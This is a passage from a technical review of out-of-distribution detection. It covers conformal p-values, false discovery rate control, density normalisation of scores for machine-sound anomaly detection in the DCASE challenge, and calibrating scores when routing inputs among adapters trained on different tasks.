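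Hennhöfer and colleagues describe ways to get more from a small dataset. For example, their Python package, nonconform, can divide the data into ten parts and score each part with a detector trained on the other nine, so that every example contributes to both training and calibration. The resulting guarantees differ from the exact one for a separate calibration set. The package can also replace ranks with a smoothed estimate of the score distribution, which allows arbitrarily small p-values but gives no finite-sample guarantee.

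Extreme-value theory offers another way past the limit. For a wide class of distributions, the part above a sufficiently high threshold $u$ approximately follows a generalised Pareto distribution. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, use it to extend conformal methods for flood forecasting. Applied to ID scores $S$, the approximation is

$$P(S > y) \approx P(S > u)\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{y-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}, \qquad y \ge u.$$

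The scale $\sigma$ measures how far scores typically extend beyond $u$, and the shape $\xi$ describes how slowly the tail decays. The engineer estimates both from the calibration scores above $u$. If $\xi = 0$, the last factor becomes $e^{-(y-u)/\sigma}$.

Suppose B has 1,000 calibration scores, 50 of them above $u = 150$, and $\sigma = 12$. A new input scores 250, higher than any of them. Its conformal p-value is about 0.001, but the extrapolated value depends strongly on $\xi$:

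| Shape $\xi$ | Estimated share of ID inputs above 250 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 8,600 |
| 0 | 1 in 83,000 |
| −0.1 | about 1 in a billion |
| −0.2 | 0 |

With 50 scores above the threshold, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.15, so the data can't reliably distinguish between these rows. The last row is 0 because a negative shape implies a maximum possible score, here $150 + 12/0.2 = 210$. *permApprox* (2026) points out that such a maximum also arises in a similar approximation of very small p-values.

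The type of score can give some indication of the right shape $\xi$. *Anomaly detection using surprisals* (2026) shows that, under weak conditions, the upper tail of the negative log-density follows this approximation with a shape of zero or more. For a single Gaussian class, the Mahalanobis score is twice the negative log-density plus a constant, so a negative $\xi$ would be suspicious. A negative $\xi$ is plausible for a nearest-neighbour distance between vectors of length one, because that distance can't exceed 2.

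Extrapolation assumes that the tail beyond the data continues the pattern of the highest calibration scores. A rare subgroup of ID inputs that is missing from the calibration set would violate this assumption. Pasche and colleagues also note that the fitted curve can put the threshold too low even when the theory applies, so they use the upper end of a confidence interval for the threshold. For a 0.1% target false-alarm rate, this could be a 99.95% interval for the score that only 0.05% of ID inputs exceed. The false-alarm rate is then at most 0.1% if the interval really has 99.95% coverage, but that coverage is only approximate.

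### What a p-value does not say

A p-value of 0.03 means that an ID input would get a p-value this low at most 3% of the time, not that the input has a 3% probability of being ID. The probability that a flagged input is OOD also depends on how common OOD inputs are and what fraction of them the detector catches.

Suppose 1% of 10,000 inputs are OOD, and a detector has an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate:

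| | Inputs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OOD | 100 | 80 |
| ID | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 575 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are correct, about 14%. If the detection rate were 10% at the same false-alarm rate, about 2% of the flags would be correct. A detector that gave every input a random score would still have valid p-values, but 1% of its flags would be correct, the same as picking inputs at random.

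Even detectors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a given p-value threshold. Suppose detector C gives 80% of OOD inputs higher scores than any ID input, and the scores of the rest are distributed like those of ID inputs. Detector D gives every OOD input the same score, which 10% of ID inputs exceed. Both have an AUROC of 90%. At a 5% false-alarm rate, C detects 81% of OOD inputs and D detects none.

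*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) reports the same effect in simulations, where detectors with equal AUROC differed by tens of percentage points in the share of anomalies they found. When the system limits the share of flags that are wrong, the results depend on how many anomalies the detector catches at very low false-alarm rates, and AUROC gives those rates little weight.

Equal p-values from two detectors therefore mean only that the input is equally unusual relative to each detector's own ID scores, not that it is equally likely to be OOD.

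### Limiting the share of wrong flags

When people have to review every flagged input, the share of flags that are wrong may matter more than the false-alarm rate. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected value of this share, counted as zero when the detector flags nothing. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values of a batch of $m$ inputs from lowest to highest, finds the largest $r$ for which

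$$p_{(r)} \le \frac{\alpha r}{m},$$

and flags the $r$ inputs with the lowest p-values. If all $m$ inputs were ID, about $m\,p_{(r)}$ of them would have p-values this low, so $m\,p_{(r)}/r$ is a cautious estimate of the share of wrong flags. In the example above, a cut-off of 0.05 gives $10{,}000 \times 0.05/575$, or 87%, close to the true 86%. With a target of 10%, the procedure would lower the cut-off until the estimate fell to 10%.

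A small calibration set can prevent the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure from flagging anything. With 100 calibration examples, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, so at $\alpha = 0.10$ the procedure must flag at least 991 inputs in a batch of 10,000, or none. If only 100 of the inputs are OOD, it will almost never flag any, however well the detector separates them from the rest. Flagging just those 100 requires at least 999 calibration examples.

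Hennhöfer and Preisach give an example with 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 test inputs and a 10% target. In this setting, the procedure flags either no inputs or at least ten. If the batch contains ten anomalies and the detector separates them perfectly, the procedure finds them all. If it contains five, the average detection rate is 3.1% even with perfect separation, so better ranking can't help. The procedure flags the five only when several normal inputs also happen to get very low p-values.

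The p-values are dependent because they all use the same calibration set. If its scores are unusually low, every new input gets a lower p-value. Bates and colleagues prove that, despite this dependence, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure keeps the FDR at or below $\alpha$ times the share of ID inputs in the batch.

The dependence between p-values does invalidate Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of a whole batch to test whether it contains any outliers. With three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, a test designed for a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 20.5% in large samples. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the rate is at least 71.7%. Bates and colleagues derive a correction for this test, and their adjusted p-values also avoid the problem. Merging several models' p-values for a single input raises separate questions about dependence.

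### Results on benchmark data

Bates and colleagues tested the procedure on seven benchmark datasets with up to 2,000 calibration examples. Their detector was an isolation forest, which scores an input by how few random splits of the data separate it from the rest, but the same steps would apply to distance scores. Outliers made up 10% of each test set, and the target FDR was 20%. They used a variant of Benjamini-Hochberg that also estimates the share of ID inputs.

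They repeated the experiment with different training and calibration sets. In the table below, "unlucky FDR" is the 90th percentile of the FDR across these repetitions, and the "adjusted" p-values should keep the FDR within the target in at least 90% of repetitions.

| Dataset | Mean FDR | Unlucky FDR | Detection rate | Unlucky FDR, adjusted | Detection rate, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 19.6% | 22.8% | 98.1% | 19.8% | 98.0% |
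| KDDCup99 | 19.4% | 23.0% | 75.4% | 16.8% | 68.4% |
| Credit card | 19.1% | 22.8% | 67.9% | 20.2% | 61.1% |
| Digits | 20.2% | 26.6% | 41.7% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Mammography | 18.7% | 28.6% | 17.6% | 17.0% | 5.9% |
| Cover | 9.9% | 29.7% | 1.2% | 14.8% | 0.6% |
| ALOI | 2.5% | 4.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The average FDR was never more than 0.2 points above the target, and on Cover and ALOI it was far below. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 98.1%. The adjustment removed almost no detections on Shuttle, where the outliers were easy to find, but more than three quarters of them on Digits. It loses detections partly because it raises the smallest possible p-value. With 1,000 calibration examples, 1,000 test inputs and a 10% target, the Simes version raises the smallest nonzero number of inputs that can be flagged from 10 to 46.

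Detecting that a batch contains outliers is easier than identifying which inputs are outliers. When Bates and colleagues tested batches of ten inputs from Digits with the adjusted p-values, they detected 81.4% of the contaminated batches, even with a stricter FDR target of 10%.

Hennhöfer and colleagues report a similar result for Shuttle with their package. With an isolation forest, 1,000 calibration examples and a 20% target, 18% of flags were wrong and the detection rate was 99%.

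### Recent extensions

FDR control limits the share of wrong flags only on average over repeated batches, so the share in any one batch can be much higher. The guarantee also fails if an analyst raises the target after seeing too few flags at 5%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) addresses both problems with an upper limit on the actual share of wrong flags that holds for every cut-off at once.

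Conformal p-values depend only on ranks, so a computer can simulate how ID p-values vary together by drawing random numbers, without knowing anything about the detector or the data. Many such simulations give a curve that, with 90% probability, stays above the number of ID inputs flagged at every cut-off. Dividing this curve by the total number of inputs actually flagged gives an upper limit on the fraction of flagged inputs that are ID. The limit held at every cut-off in 96 of 100 simulated outlier-detection experiments, and in 92 of 100 runs of a drug-screening task that used similar p-values to select promising compounds.

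Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, use information such as an input's time or location to judge where outliers are likely. They pair each test input with a held-out ID example and divide both p-values by the same weight, which is larger where outliers seem more common. They then estimate the number of wrong flags from the pairs in which the ID example gets the lower value. They prove that this controls the FDR, but it needs as many extra ID examples as there are test inputs. They also warn that trying several detectors and keeping the best can inflate the error rate. Their selection procedure avoids this by treating the two members of each pair symmetrically until it has chosen a detector.

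Vejling and colleagues test entire data sources instead of single inputs. For example, a hospital that wants to buy X-ray images from other hospitals could use a small sample from each seller to test whether more than a chosen share of that seller's data is OOD. One version of their test also controls the expected share of sources that the buyer wrongly rejects.

The basic conformal guarantee also averages over all ID inputs, so false-alarm rates can differ widely between classes. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) develops localised p-values for inputs that are unusual only in their context, and proves that these p-values remain valid with a finite calibration set.

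## Correcting for uneven density between domains

A single detector often scores inputs from several domains without domain labels. Z-scores and p-values can't correct a mismatch between those domains, because both keep one detector's inputs in their original order. If ordinary inputs from one domain score higher than OOD inputs from another, they will still rank higher after either conversion. The correction has to depend on where an input lies in the embedding space.

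Most of the evidence comes from detecting machine faults by sound, a task in the annual DCASE challenge on acoustic scenes and events. In the 2025 edition, entrants receive 990 normal recordings of each machine from a source domain and 10 from a target domain, where the speed, load, microphone position or background noise differs (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2025, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2025 Challenge Task 2*). Normal recordings from both domains count as ID, and faults as OOD. The test recordings have no domain label, and one threshold must serve both domains. The 2026 edition keeps these rules and adds a second microphone (Nishida, Harada and colleagues, 2026, *Description and Discussion on DCASE 2026 Challenge Task 2*).

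Nearest-neighbour distances tend to be longer in the target domain, partly because it has few reference examples. *Local Density-Based Anomaly Score Normalization for Domain Generalization* (Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also attributes the difference to training, which packs source recordings into compact clusters. The model learns little or nothing from target recordings, so their clusters can have a very different density.

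### An AUROC that depends on the shared scale

DCASE computes each domain's AUROC by comparing that domain's normal recordings with faults from both domains. Suppose a detector separates normal recordings from faults perfectly within each domain, but every target recording scores higher than every source recording. The source AUROC is 100%. With equal numbers of source and target faults, the target AUROC is 50%, because normal target recordings score below the target faults but above the source faults. Unlike an AUROC computed within a single domain, this version falls when the domains' scores are on different scales. *MIMII DG* (2022), which introduced one of the datasets, expects a detector to work with "the same threshold regardless of the domain".

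The target AUROC can fall below 50%. The organisers' autoencoder baseline for 2025 scored 71.0% on source recordings of fans and 38.8% on target recordings, so a normal target recording usually scored higher than a recording of a fault. Improving detection in one domain often harms it in the other. Among the top 20 teams in 2025, those with a higher source AUROC tended to have a lower target AUROC, and only four of the 35 teams beat the baselines in both domains.

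The official score is the harmonic mean of the two AUROCs and a partial AUROC restricted to false-alarm rates up to 10%, taken over all machines. A harmonic mean penalises low values, so excellent performance in the source domain can't compensate for poor performance in the target domain.

### Dividing by the distance between neighbours

Wilkinghoff and colleagues compare an input's distance to a reference example with that example's distances to its own neighbours. Let $D$ be the distance between two embeddings, $y$ a reference example, and $y_1,\dots,y_K$ its $K$ nearest neighbours among the other reference examples. The normalised score is

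$$s_{\text{ratio}}(x) = \min_y \frac{D(x,y)}{b(y)}, \qquad b(y)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} D(y,y_k).$$

The denominators don't depend on the input, so an engineer can compute them once and store one number per reference example. The method needs no domain labels for either the reference or the test recordings.

Take $K=1$ and two recordings, and assume that no other reference example gives either of them a lower score:

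| | Distance to reference | Reference's distance to its neighbour | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, near a dense cluster | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Normal, in a sparse region | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 | 0 |

No single raw threshold works for both recordings, because it would have to be below 0.04 to catch the fault and at least 0.10 to accept the normal recording. A threshold of 1.5 on the ratio classifies both correctly.

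The last column shows a variant that subtracts $b(y)$ instead of dividing by it. It also separates the two recordings, for example at a threshold of 0.01, but it treats sparse regions differently. The detector accepts an input if it lies close enough to at least one reference example, so each threshold $t$ gives every example its own acceptance radius:

$$\text{ratio: } D(x,y) \le t\,b(y), \qquad\qquad \text{difference: } D(x,y) \le t + b(y).$$

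With a threshold of 1.5 for the ratio and 0.01 for the difference, both rules accept inputs within 0.03 of the dense example. Around the sparse example, the ratio rule accepts inputs within 0.15, while the difference rule accepts only those within 0.11.

Whether $b(y)$ is the sum or the average of the $K$ distances matters a great deal for the difference but not for the ratio, where the choice changes every score by the same factor. With $K=16$, the sum is about 0.32 for the dense example and 1.6 for the sparse one. An input 0.04 from the dense example and 0.5 from the sparse one therefore scores $-0.28$ against the first and $-1.1$ against the second. The sparse example gives the lowest score for almost any input, including faults. *Training-Free Model Selection and Domain-Aware Score Calibration* (Mkrtchian, 2026) reports this collapse, with the official score on the 2025 evaluation machines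 falling from 60.2% with $K=1$ to 49.7% with $K=16$.

### Why the division comes first

The local outlier factor (LOF), an older method from outlier detection, also compares local densities. It first finds the input's $K$ nearest reference examples by raw distance, then divides their average density by the density around the input. With $K=1$ and nearest reference example $y$, the standard LOF formula reduces to

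$$\text{LOF}(x) = \max\left(1,\; \frac{D(x,y)}{D(y,y_1)}\right).$$

LOF uses the same ratio as before, except that it chooses $y$ before dividing and never goes below 1. Suppose a normal target recording lies 0.09 from a dense source example, whose own neighbour is 0.02 away, and 0.10 from a sparse target example, whose own neighbour is 0.10 away. LOF picks the source example because it is slightly closer, and the score is 4.5. Dividing first gives 4.5 for the source example and 1 for the target example, so the score is the minimum, 1. *Keeping the Balance* (Wilkinghoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which presents the first version of the method, also criticises LOF because averaging over several neighbours can mix examples from both domains.

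Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Scoring Backends Matter More Than Pooling*, show how badly scoring can go wrong when the nearest reference example is chosen before correcting for density. They divided the distance to that example by its average distance to its own five nearest neighbours. On fans from the 2023 development set, the target AUROC rose from 55.7% to 86.3%, but the source AUROC fell from 86.2% to 32.4%. The source recordings of fans form an unusually tight cluster, in which 11 directions account for 90% of the variance, compared with at least 40 for every other machine. The denominators in such a cluster are tiny, so even a slightly unusual normal recording gets a high ratio.

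Dividing first helps when a single denominator is unusually small, because another nearby example can supply a lower ratio, but it can't help when the whole cluster is tight. Mkrtchian divided first and then calibrated the scores by domain. On the 2025 fans, the source AUROC still fell from 61.2% to 43.4%, while the target AUROC rose from 41.2% to 57.0%.

### Results by method, embedding and year

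Wilkinghoff and colleagues compared the methods on four years of DCASE data, 2022 to 2025, using $K=1$ for LOF and both of their own variants. Averaged over five embedding systems, the scores were:

| Method | Source | Target | Both domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, no correction | 65.0% | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| LOF | 59.5% | 58.6% | 59.7% |
| Domain-wise z-scores | 61.9% | 58.9% | 61.4% |
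| Local density, difference | 62.4% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
| Local density, ratio | 61.0% | 60.8% | 61.5% |

Taking the ratio reduced the gap between the domains from 12.2 points to 0.2, but lowered performance in the source domain by 4 points. Taking the difference instead kept more of the source performance and gave a slightly better overall result. LOF with $K=1$ differs from the ratio mainly in the order of operations, and their results are 1.8 points apart, so the order seems to matter.

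Both variants improved the combined score for every embedding:

| Embedding | No correction | Domain-wise z-scores | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the machine sounds | 58.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 61.8% |
| Ten such models, scores averaged | 58.3% | 64.1% | 64.5% | 64.3% |
| OpenL3, pretrained | 56.7% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 58.6% |
| BEATs, pretrained | 59.3% | 61.5% | 62.8% | 62.0% |
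| EAT, pretrained | 58.5% | 60.0% | 61.3% | 60.9% |

Results differ widely between years, which the averages don't show. The ratio's effect on the official evaluation-set score, in percentage points, was measured by three groups, including Matsumoto, Fujimura and colleagues (2025) in *Adjusting Bias in Anomaly Scores via Variance Minimization*.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
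| Wilkinghoff and colleagues, trained embedding, $K=16$ | −1.6 | | | +2.6 | +1.5 | |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, trained embedding, $K=8$ | | −0.8 | −0.7 | +3.6 | −3.6 | |
| Mkrtchian, BEATs, $K=1$ | | | | +4.6 | +1.5 | +5.2 |

The 2020 data contain no domain shift, so the method had little to correct. The direction of the effect varies across the 2024 results, probably because of both the embedding and the choice of $K$.

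An engineer may not be able to tell in advance whether the correction will help. In Mkrtchian's experiments on 2025 data, the ratio with $K=1$ lowered the score on the development machines from 58.7% to 56.5%, but raised it on the evaluation machines from 55.8% to 61.0%. Anyone who chose a method by its development score would have rejected the ratio. Across 45 configurations of several scoring methods, the rank correlation between development and evaluation scores was only 0.06.

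### Z-scores for each domain

Before local density normalisation, Saengthong and Shinozaki (2024), in *Deep Generic Representations for Domain-Generalized Anomalous Sound Detection*, handled the mismatch with ordinary z-scores. Their system, GenRep, keeps source and target recordings in separate reference banks and measures an input's distance to each, $d_s$ and $d_t$. It standardises each distance by the mean and standard deviation for its bank, and takes the lower result:

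$$s(x) = \min\left(\frac{d_s(x)-\mu_s}{\sigma_s},\; \frac{d_t(x)-\mu_t}{\sigma_t}\right).$$

This requires a domain label for every reference recording but not for the test recording. On the 2023 evaluation set, it raised the target AUROC from 60.8% to 77.2% and lowered the source AUROC from 84.8% to 80.1%. The official score rose from 67.3% to 73.4%. Filling out the small target bank with artificial examples, each a blend of 90% target and 10% source, raised the official score further, to 73.8%. These absolute scores are optimistic because Saengthong and Shinozaki report results from the best-performing layer of the model for each machine.

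Z-scoring requires another labelled bank, mean and standard deviation for each new domain, whereas local density normalisation only requires adding the new recordings to the common reference set. Z-scoring also applies one correction to a whole domain, even if its clusters differ in density.

It also matters which scores are used to compute the means and standard deviations. For their comparison, Wilkinghoff and colleagues used all the test scores, following Saengthong and Shinozaki's implementation in *GenRep for First-Shot Unsupervised Anomalous Sound Detection of DCASE 2025 Challenge* (2025). A deployed system that did this would have to collect a batch of recordings before it could score any of them, and faults in the batch would shift the statistics. When Wilkinghoff and colleagues used training scores instead, the results got worse. Mkrtchian had more success with training scores, leaving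 each recording out of the reference set when scoring it. The official score on the 2025 evaluation machines rose from 55.8% to 58.7%, still below the 61.0% from the ratio.

### Setting the shared threshold

Higher AUROCs in both domains don't guarantee equal false-alarm rates. The ratio removes differences in scale between clusters, but the distributions of normalised scores can still differ in shape, for example because the clusters have different intrinsic dimensions.

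Mkrtchian measured false-alarm rates at a shared threshold for a different correction, which converts each score to its quantile among the training scores of its domain and weights the two domains by how close the input lies to each. At a threshold meant to give 10% false alarms, the average gap between the domains' false-alarm rates fell from 31 to 16 percentage points over 15 machines, but it grew on the seven development machines alone. The overall false-alarm rate was about 21%, twice the target. Applying this calibration on top of the ratio barely changed the official score, from 61.04% to 61.05%.

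Setting a 5% threshold for a domain by ranks takes at least 19 recordings, so ten target recordings are too few. Reusing the reference examples for calibration also introduces a bias specific to this method. Suppose an engineer scores each reference example $y$ against all the others with $K=1$, but keeps the stored denominators. The denominator for every other example $y'$ was computed with $y$ as a possible neighbour, so it is at most $D(y,y')$. The ratio is therefore never below 1, although new normal inputs often score below 1. The threshold would be too high, and the detector would miss faults. To avoid this, the engineer has to recompute the denominators without $y$.

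### When a neighbourhood leaves its cluster

Wilkinghoff and colleagues now recommend $K=1$ unless there is a specific reason to use another value. A larger $K$ should give a steadier estimate of local density, and *Keeping the Balance* recommended values from 16 to 32, but that paper used a simplified performance measure. With the official measure, Wilkinghoff and colleagues found that higher values often hurt performance, especially on the 2024 evaluation set.

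A target recording can have at most nine target neighbours, so with $K=16$ at least seven must come from the source domain. If the nine are at a distance of 0.10 and the seven at 0.40, the average distance is 0.23. Dividing by this average gives a fault 0.20 away a ratio of 0.87, compared with 2 for $K=1$. A normal source recording that is as far from its reference example as that example's own neighbours gets a ratio of 1, so it now scores as more anomalous than the fault.

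Wilkinghoff, Wichern and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, call this crossing a cluster exit and choose $K$ separately for each reference example. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the distances to the $K$ nearest neighbours, $d_1 \le d_2 \le \dots \le d_K$, and compute the ratios $r_k = d_k/d_{k+1}$. A low ratio marks a jump.
2. Average each ratio with the next one to smooth out small fluctuations.
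3. End the neighbourhood at the earliest ratio among the lowest 4%. With $K=64$, these are about three ratios.
4. Use only two neighbours if $r_1$ is below 0.85 or more than 2% above the lowest ratio.

The last rule overrides the third wherever there is a clear jump in the distances. In the example with distances of 0.10 and 0.40, the lowest ratio is 0.25 and $r_1$ is 1, so the algorithm keeps two neighbours instead of all nine target recordings. It uses larger neighbourhoods only where the distances grow smoothly.

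This may be why the gain over a fixed $K=2$ is small. Across five embeddings and five datasets, the average score was 62.90% without normalisation, 65.90% with $K=2$, and 66.09% with cluster-exit detection, a final gain of 0.19 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.35). On the 2020 data, which have no domain shift, the score fell by 0.06 points. The main benefit is that performance stays nearly level as the maximum $K$ grows, whereas with a fixed $K$ it usually declines towards the uncorrected result.

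Matsumoto and colleagues instead adjust how strongly the density affects the score. They subtract $\alpha\,b(y)$, where $b(y)$ is now the average neighbour distance, and choose the $\alpha$ that minimises the variance of normal scores:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(D, b)}{\mathrm{Var}(b)}.$$

Here $D$ is a normal recording's distance to its nearest reference example, and $b$ is that example's average neighbour distance. $\alpha^*$ is the slope from regressing $D$ on $b$, so the method subtracts the part of the distance that local density predicts. If the two are uncorrelated, $\alpha^*$ is 0 and the raw distance remains. On the 2023 evaluation set, with one of the two training procedures and $K=8$, the official score was 57.0% for raw distances, 65.3% for the ratio and 67.4% for subtraction. In the cluster-exit experiments, a logarithmic form of the correction raised the average for $K=2$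 from 65.90% to 66.89%, a larger gain than choosing $K$ adaptively gave.

### One stray reference example

A mislabelled fault or a corrupted recording in the reference set usually lies far from everything else. With raw distances, it makes only points close to it look normal, but local density normalisation gives it a larger acceptance radius than any other reference point.

Suppose a stray recording's nearest neighbour is 0.50 away. At a threshold of 1.5, the detector accepts anything within 0.75 of the stray recording, compared with 0.03 for the dense example above. This wide radius can hide faults elsewhere in the embedding space. The fault 0.04 from the dense cluster is probably also about 0.5 from the stray recording, so its ratio is about 1 instead of 2, and the detector accepts it.

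Matsumoto and colleagues found a case among the pumps in the 2021 data where density correction made detection worse. One training recording lay apart from the rest, with many faults around it. The AUROC was 86.7% for raw distances, 67.0% for the ratio and 44.0% for the variance-minimising version. Over the whole 2021 development set, the official scores for the same three methods were 67.3%, 63.4% and 52.5%. With their other training procedure, which let the class centres move, the scores were 68.8%, 69.4% and 67.0%, so the damage depends heavily on how the embedding arranges the recordings.

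Changing $K$ doesn't solve the problem, because a stray recording is far from all its neighbours. Before deployment, an engineer can sort the reference examples by their stored denominators and listen to those with the highest. Capping the denominators would also limit the damage, but it would weaken the correction for genuine target recordings, which are isolated too.

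## Choosing between adapters trained on different tasks

In a library of adapters, an input that is in-distribution for one adapter is usually out-of-distribution for all the others. If the scores are poorly scaled, the system can send an input to the wrong adapter, reject an input that an adapter could have handled, or accept one that no adapter should handle.

### One threshold for eleven image datasets

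The CLIP system of Yu and colleagues routes inputs by the lowest reconstruction error and has one fallback threshold for all tasks. It also uses an autoencoder trained on Tiny ImageNet, a general set of images, to help recognise unfamiliar inputs.

Yu and colleagues don't report routing errors directly, but their accuracy figures reveal some. After learning each dataset, they tested the system on all eleven. The original CLIP never changes, so its accuracy on a dataset that the system has not yet learned should stay constant. If it falls, the router must be sending some of those images to adapters trained on something else. This happened with EuroSAT, a set of satellite images that came fifth in the sequence. The table shows the accuracy on EuroSAT before the system had learned it, with two lengths of training per task:

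| Most recently learned dataset | 1,000 training steps | 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Caltech101 (objects) | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.4% | 28.3% |
| DTD (textures) | 45.9% | 28.2% |

The CIFAR-100 autoencoder apparently reproduced many satellite images well enough to pass the threshold, possibly because both datasets contain small, low-resolution images. Accuracy on pets and cars, however, stayed at 89.1% and 64.5% until the system learned those datasets, so the same threshold seems to have kept pet and car images away from the earlier adapters.

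The threshold also seems to have been too strict for some tasks. Training on the pet dataset raised accuracy on it only from 89.1% to 89.8%, although an adapter trained on pets alone reached 94.1%. Yu and colleagues note that their selector misclassified some pet images as OOD. With the longer training, accuracy on pets was 89.6%, while accuracy on cars rose from 64.5% to 89.2%, matching an adapter trained only on cars.

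Varying the threshold between 0.06 and 0.07 had little effect on average performance across eleven datasets. However, this average could obscure differences between datasets, such as a threshold that works well for cars but poorly for pets.

### Raw errors and z-scores in CLARE

CLARE, Römer and colleagues' robot system, uses z-scores only to decide whether a new task needs a new adapter. In each layer, it runs the task's demonstrations through every existing autoencoder and averages the z-scores of each autoencoder's reconstruction errors. If this average exceeds a threshold $\gamma$ for every existing autoencoder, the layer gets a new adapter. Otherwise, the new task reuses the adapter linked to the autoencoder with the lowest average raw error. If no layer qualifies for a new adapter, the system still adds one to the shallowest layer. Every task gets its own autoencoder in each layer,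 even when it reuses an adapter. Without one, the system could send the task's inputs to an adapter added later and change the features that deeper layers receive.

Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 20 reduced the number of adapters from 60 to 16 over ten simulated tasks, with only a slight loss of performance. Since the router compares raw errors, the z-scores mainly affect how much memory the system uses.

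Römer and colleagues compared CLARE with experience replay, which mixes stored examples from earlier tasks into the training data for each new task. The success rates below are averages over all tasks and all stages of learning. Forgetting is the average drop in a task's success rate, in percentage points, after the robot has learned later tasks.

| Test | CLARE, success | Replay, success | CLARE, forgetting | Replay, forgetting |
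|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long, 10 simulated tasks | 75.1% | 60.5% | 1.9 | 22.7 |
| LIBERO-Goal, 10 simulated tasks | 89.3% | 76.0% | 0.3 | 25.1 |
| LIBERO-Spatial, 10 simulated tasks | 87.4% | 77.6% | 0.9 | 20.9 |
| Real robot arm, 5 tasks | 63.3% | 51.1% | −2.9 | 17.1 |

CLARE also learned and retained a sequence of 40 simulated tasks, on which replay forgot 23 points.

These results are indirect evidence that raw errors were good enough here. If a new autoencoder had often taken over an old task's inputs, the robot would probably have started failing at that task. But Römer and colleagues did not test routing by z-scores, so it is unknown whether normalising would have helped. Their conditions also favoured raw errors, because the autoencoders in a layer had the same design and training schedule, and each simulated task came with 50 demonstrations. The robot was tested only on tasks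 it had learned, and the router always activates an adapter, so the results don't cover unfamiliar inputs.

Raw errors are safer for choosing between autoencoders than for setting a shared threshold. All the autoencoders in a layer reconstruct the same vector, so an unusually long vector tends to raise all their errors together and may leave their order unchanged. Comparing raw errors can still fail when one autoencoder reconstructs everything better than another. Z-scores can fail too. For example, if autoencoder P has a mean error of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 on its own task, while Q has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3 on its own, an input from P's task can get a lower z-score from Q than from P because Q's standard deviation is larger.

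| Input | Error in P | Error in Q | z-score in P | z-score in Q | Lowest error | Lowest z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Q's task | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 | P (wrong) | Q |
| From P's task | 1.5 | 6 | 1 | 0.33 | P | Q (wrong) |

Choosing the adapter with the lowest raw error favours P, because P reconstructs most inputs well. Using z-scores instead favours Q, whose errors vary so much that almost no input looks unusual. Adding 2 to P's errors would send both inputs to the right adapter, but this correction can't be calculated from the mean and standard deviation of each autoencoder's errors on its own inputs, because it depends on how each autoencoder scores the other's inputs.

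### Learning one scale and one shift per task

Kim, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2022) learn such corrections from examples in *Continual Learning Based on OOD Detection and Task Masking*. Their system, CLOM, trains a classifier for each task inside one shared network, and masks protect the parts that earlier tasks need. Each classifier also learns to recognise rotated images as separate classes, which stand in for OOD data. At test time, the system runs an image through every task's classifier and chooses the class with the highest output.

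Because the classifiers learn separately, their outputs can differ in size. Kim and colleagues point out that this can cause wrong choices even if every classifier perfectly rejects images from other tasks. They therefore multiply the outputs of task $k$ by a scale $a_k$ and add a shift $b_k$. If $f_{k,c}(x)$ is the output for class $c$ of task $k$, the calibrated probability of that class is

$$p(k,c \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(a_k f_{k,c}(x)+b_k\big)}{\sum_{k'}\sum_{c'}\exp\big(a_{k'} f_{k',c'}(x)+b_{k'}\big)}.$$

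With the network frozen, they choose the scales and shifts that minimise the cross-entropy over a set $M$ of stored examples:

$$L = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,k,c)\in M}\log p(k,c\mid x).$$

The loss is large when the correct class gets a low probability. If the outputs of task 3 are generally too high, images from other tasks get low probabilities for their correct classes, and minimising the loss lowers $a_3$ or $b_3$.

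An adapter router could use the same method with distances. It would replace the class outputs with one negated distance per adapter, and learn from each example's correct adapter instead of its class:

$$L_{\text{route}} = -\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(x,j)\in M}\log\frac{\exp\big(-a_j s_j(x)-b_j\big)}{\sum_{i}\exp\big(-a_i s_i(x)-b_i\big)}.$$

Z-scoring is the special case where $a_j = 1/\sigma_j$ and $b_j = -\mu_j/\sigma_j$. To z-score a new adapter, an engineer needs only that adapter's scores on its own ID examples. Learned calibration also needs labelled examples from all the earlier tasks, run through the new detector. It refits every scale and shift because the new adapter's score is compared with those of all the old ones. This can be impossible if privacy rules or storage limits prevent the system from keeping old data. Römer and colleagues designed CLARE for that situation.

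The loss also doesn't set a threshold for falling back to the base model. Adding the same constant to every $b_j$ leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the examples determine how the adapters compare with one another but not what counts as too far from all of them. The probabilities always sum to 1, even for an input unlike anything in the library. An engineer who wants a fallback has to set a separate threshold on the calibrated distances.

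Kim and colleagues stored 20 examples per class for most datasets and 10 for Tiny ImageNet. The last column of this table gives the accuracy when the system is told which task each image belongs to:

| Dataset | Tasks | Not calibrated | Calibrated | Task known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
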